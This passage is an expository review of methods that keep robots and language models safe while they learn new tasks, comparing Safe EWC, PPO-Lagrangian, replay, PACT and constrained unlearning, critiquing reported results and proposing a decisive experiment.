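On the robot arm, the methods with the lowest costs almost never finished the task, but this apparently harsh trade-off may be due to the limit itself. Coursey and colleagues kept the limit of 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees tolerable, but these methods limit the total over an episode. Over 500 steps, that allows an average tilt of a twentieth of a degree, and a mug lying on its side adds 90 to the total in a single step. With a limit this tight, the multiplier will tend to keep rising until the arm hardly attempts the task. Safe EWC kept the penalty weight of 5 used for the running robots, so a fallen mug reduced its reward by 450 points per step.

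The results for the button task also suggest that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Plain PPO succeeded every time, with a total cost of 4,296. Safe EWC succeeded 39% of the time with a cost of 42,172, and PPO-Lagrangian 28% of the time with a cost of 121,709. An arm that quickly learns to reach the button may knock the mug less often than one that keeps fumbling nearby. However, the spreads between seeds often exceed the averages.

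### Why keeping the reward did not keep the limit

EWC protects the weights that determined the robot's earlier behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe. PPO with EWC had learned to speed, so EWC helped it keep speeding. CF-EWC protects unsafe behaviour less, but its objective does not discourage it, and the reward still favours speed.

CPO had the opposite problem. It learned to be careful with the mug, but its cost jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. The definition of safety stayed the same, but CPO controls only the cost of the current task, so nothing protected the actions that had kept the mug upright. On the running robots, every method had more violations just after a change.

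A learned multiplier can also fall towards zero during a task that incurs little cost. HalfCheetah is slow with its front leg missing, and PPO-Lagrangian's total cost was only 77, compared with 1,611 on the intact body. If the multiplier falls during this task, the robot faces little penalty for speeding at first when the leg comes back. Saving a separate multiplier for each body would be an obvious remedy, but the study didn't test it.

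It is also unclear whether EWC helps Safe EWC stay safe, because the researchers did not test PPO with the altered reward but without EWC. The penalty in the reward might be enough on its own. In a related test, they moved the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, and safety fell sharply. The new term probably had no effect at all, rather than being too weak, as the researchers suggest. The results match those of ordinary PPO with EWC to the last digit, including the standard deviations. A measured cost is a constant during optimisation, so adding it to the loss gives no gradient.

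Coursey and colleagues conclude that current methods don't solve the problem and that future ones should retain safety constraints explicitly. They consider extending PPO-Lagrangian to changing tasks a promising direction. Before a new task begins, *SafeAdapt* (2026) calculates a region of weight settings in which the policy provably stays safe on the old task. It then projects every update back into that region. The guarantee covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, because the method has to check every safety-critical state. For larger networks, the region can also be smaller than necessary, which leaves less room to learn.

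### Language models fine-tuned on harmless data

A language model fine-tuned on harmless data can forget to refuse harmful requests, much as a classifier trained on new digits forgets the old ones. This happens because an objective that rewards good answers to maths problems, for example, does not reward refusals.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety training as the first task in a sequence and fine-tuning as the second. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that look suspicious. They then fine-tuned it on maths, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing code.

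To protect the first task, they tried EWC, A-GEM with a memory of safety examples, and two methods that penalise other kinds of change:

- Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in how the network represents the new task's text internally.
- Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful requests with the safe model's raw output scores and penalises any departure from those scores.

Each cell gives the share of harmful test requests that got an unsafe answer, then the score on the new task. All the training data here was harmless.

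| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8 | 6.2%, 95.4 | 46.4%, 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8 | 1.6%, 92.2 | 8.7%, 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4 | 2.1%, 94.5 | 4.3%, 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5%, 22.0 | 0.7%, 94.4 | 0.5%, 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6 | 1.6%, 95.4 | 0.4%, 20.7 |

Only A-GEM uses a constraint, and it applies to each step rather than to the total loss of safety. Alssum and colleagues write that A-GEM's correction keeps the safety loss from exceeding its original value, but small increases can still add up. EWC, LwF and DER use fixed penalties. EWC's penalty was too weak on maths, yet it cut the model's coding score by more than half. A learned multiplier is supposed to correct this kind of mismatch.

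DER and A-GEM worked very well with few stored examples, 250 for maths and sentiment and 500 for code. A learned multiplier therefore has little room to reduce unsafe answers further in this setting. It could do more about needless refusals. In a harder test, with some harmful examples in the training data, Alssum and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless requests that only looked suspicious:

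| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |

DER stores only harmful requests, so its stored examples don't train the model to keep answering harmless ones. But the comparison doesn't include the safe model before fine-tuning. If that model already refused 15% of these requests, DER only preserved an existing fault. LwF looks best here, but its unsafe-answer rates in this test are identical to those for harmless data on all three tasks, so one table may contain figures copied from the other.

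Another remedy is to mix safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, into the new data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 4. Without safety examples the score was 2.37. Adding 150 chosen at random lowered it to 1.48, and adding 150 spread evenly over different kinds of harm lowered it to 1.19. With 1,000 examples the two methods scored almost the same (0.57 and 0.53), but too many examples made the model refuse harmless requests. Their best result with 100 examples cut the score by 41%. Those examples added 0.5% to the data, although the abstract gives 0.05%.

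This remedy has no limit or multiplier either. The number of added examples acts as a fixed weight, and Pham and colleagues mainly show that a small number of examples has more effect when they are well chosen.

### Protecting the words of refusal

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect a much smaller part of the model's behaviour. Their method, PACT, works as follows:

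1. Compare a safety-trained model with its untrained base version on harmful requests, and find the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised most. For Qwen 2.5 these include "I", "cannot" and "assistant".
2. Give each of these tokens a weight equal to its average rise in probability.
3. Fine-tune on the new task, and penalise the model when its probabilities for these tokens depart from a weighted version of the safe model's.

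The paper describes the tokens as constrained, but PACT trains on the ordinary loss plus 3 times the penalty. The weight stays at 3 throughout training and there is no limit, so PACT is a fixed-penalty method.

Plain fine-tuning on harmless data barely affected the model's safety. After fine-tuning on news classification, Qwen 2.5 gave unsafe answers to 8% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, up from 7%. PACT reduced this to 6% but also lowered accuracy on the news task from 90.9% to 88.6%. The reported rates are multiples of half a point, which implies about 200 prompts, so the difference between 8% and 6% is only about four answers.

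When a tenth of the data was harmful, PACT kept unsafe answers to 13.5% instead of 95%. Little of this advantage came from the choice of tokens, since a penalty on the whole vocabulary left 73% of answers unsafe and a penalty on only the safety tokens left 69%. Weighting the tokens lowered this to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from correcting the safe model's predictions, which become less reliable on harmful text.

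Wang and colleagues report no measure of needless refusals, a serious omission for a method that strengthens words like "cannot". The weighting could also make the model refuse too much. Suppose the safe model gives two safety tokens equal probability, and their weights are 3 and 1. The target then becomes 75% and 25%, so even the unchanged safe model would incur a penalty, and training would push it towards the first token. This might help explain why PACT ended slightly safer than the model it started from. Training took 1.6 times as long as plain fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory.

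### Unlearning reverses the roles

Sometimes forgetting is the aim, for example when a developer has to remove private or copyrighted text from a model. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, make forgetting the objective and retention the constraint:

minimise the forgetting loss, subject to retention loss ≤ (1 + α) × its original value

The retention loss is the usual prediction error on text the model should retain. The forgetting loss, computed on text the model should forget, is the squared gap between the highest and average raw scores at each position. It is lowest when the model gives every possible next token the same score.

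If the original retention loss is 0.50 and α is 0.1, the limit is 0.55, and training can concentrate on forgetting as long as the loss stays below that limit. With a fixed weight instead of a limit, training would still push to improve retention, which Entesari and colleagues argue wastes effort and makes forgetting harder.

The original model strictly satisfies its limit whenever α is positive, so the problem meets Slater's condition. Both losses are also convex in the model's raw scores, so the problem has no duality gap for an ideal, fully flexible model. Safety retention could use the same set-up, with refusals as the data to retain, because a model is safest before fine-tuning.

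In one test, models had to forget 10% of a set of invented author biographies. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, forgetting success rose from 0.01 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and general usefulness rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But a model that had never seen the biographies scored only 0.69 for forgetting, so the constrained model went further than needed, and its writing on the forgotten topics was often incoherent. The constraint limits damage to other knowledge, but the objective doesn't include a level of forgetting at which to stop.

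The limit also failed to protect all the knowledge it was meant to. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained to forget news articles, its score on retained knowledge fell from 0.56 to 0.40, the lowest of all the unlearning methods tested. Evidently, a model's average prediction error can stay low while it loses many of the facts it should keep. The other methods all used a fixed weight of 1, so the experiments don't show whether a tuned weight would have done as well.

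### Learned multipliers for safety in 2026

Researchers have begun to use learned multipliers to preserve safety as models learn new tasks, with mixed results. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes language models under a limit on the chance of losing safety rather than on the average loss. Its main method is designed to keep the model within the limit throughout training, but it requires an extra gradient calculation. A variant that needs less computation uses multiplier updates from constrained unlearning. The two methods scored within 0.02 of each other on the new tasks, but models trained with the multiplier variant were more harmful after training on news and maths, and about equally harmful after training on sentiment.

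This result is consistent with the usual lag in multipliers, but the comparison is with a stricter constrained method, so we can't tell from it whether multipliers work better than fixed penalties.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studies steering vectors, directions that developers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. These vectors can also weaken safety. The method adjusts a vector to restore safety while limiting how much of the intended effect is lost and how often the model refuses needlessly. Each limit has its own multiplier, and the multipliers usually settled during training. The finished vectors came close to meeting both limits. Fixed weights would need tuning for every vector and every strength at which it is applied. The method doesn't fine-tune the model, but its limit on needless refusals would suit DER and PACT well.

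### An experiment that could settle it

For language models, the test should use a sequence of perhaps five harmless tasks, because a single task gives a fixed weight no chance to become outdated. Every method would get the same stored examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. Limits would apply to both halves, for instance a loss at most 10% above the original model's. The comparison needs four versions:

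- learned multipliers, with a separate one for each limit
- fixed weights tuned on the first task and then left alone
- fixed weights tuned again for every task
- fixed weights set to the final values of the learned multipliers

If the multipliers beat the weights tuned once but only match the retuned ones, their benefit is saving tuning. If they beat both the retuned weights and the frozen multipliers, adapting during training is itself useful. If the weights tuned once do equally well, multipliers are unnecessary for this purpose. Telling a 1% rate of unsafe answers from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 new prompts per model, far more than the roughly 200 used for PACT's HarmBench figures.

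The robot experiments should start with the missing control, which is PPO with the altered reward but without EWC. PPO-Lagrangian should then be tested in three versions: one that resets the multiplier at each change of body, one that carries it over, and one that saves a separate multiplier for each body. The most informative measure is the number of unsafe steps in the first 50 episodes after a change, when the cost jumps. A simulator can also restore the missing leg at any time to measure the current policy's true cost on the old body. Comparing robots trained with that measurement to robots trained with only stored episodes would show how much of the difficulty comes from being unable to check whether the policy still meets an old limit.
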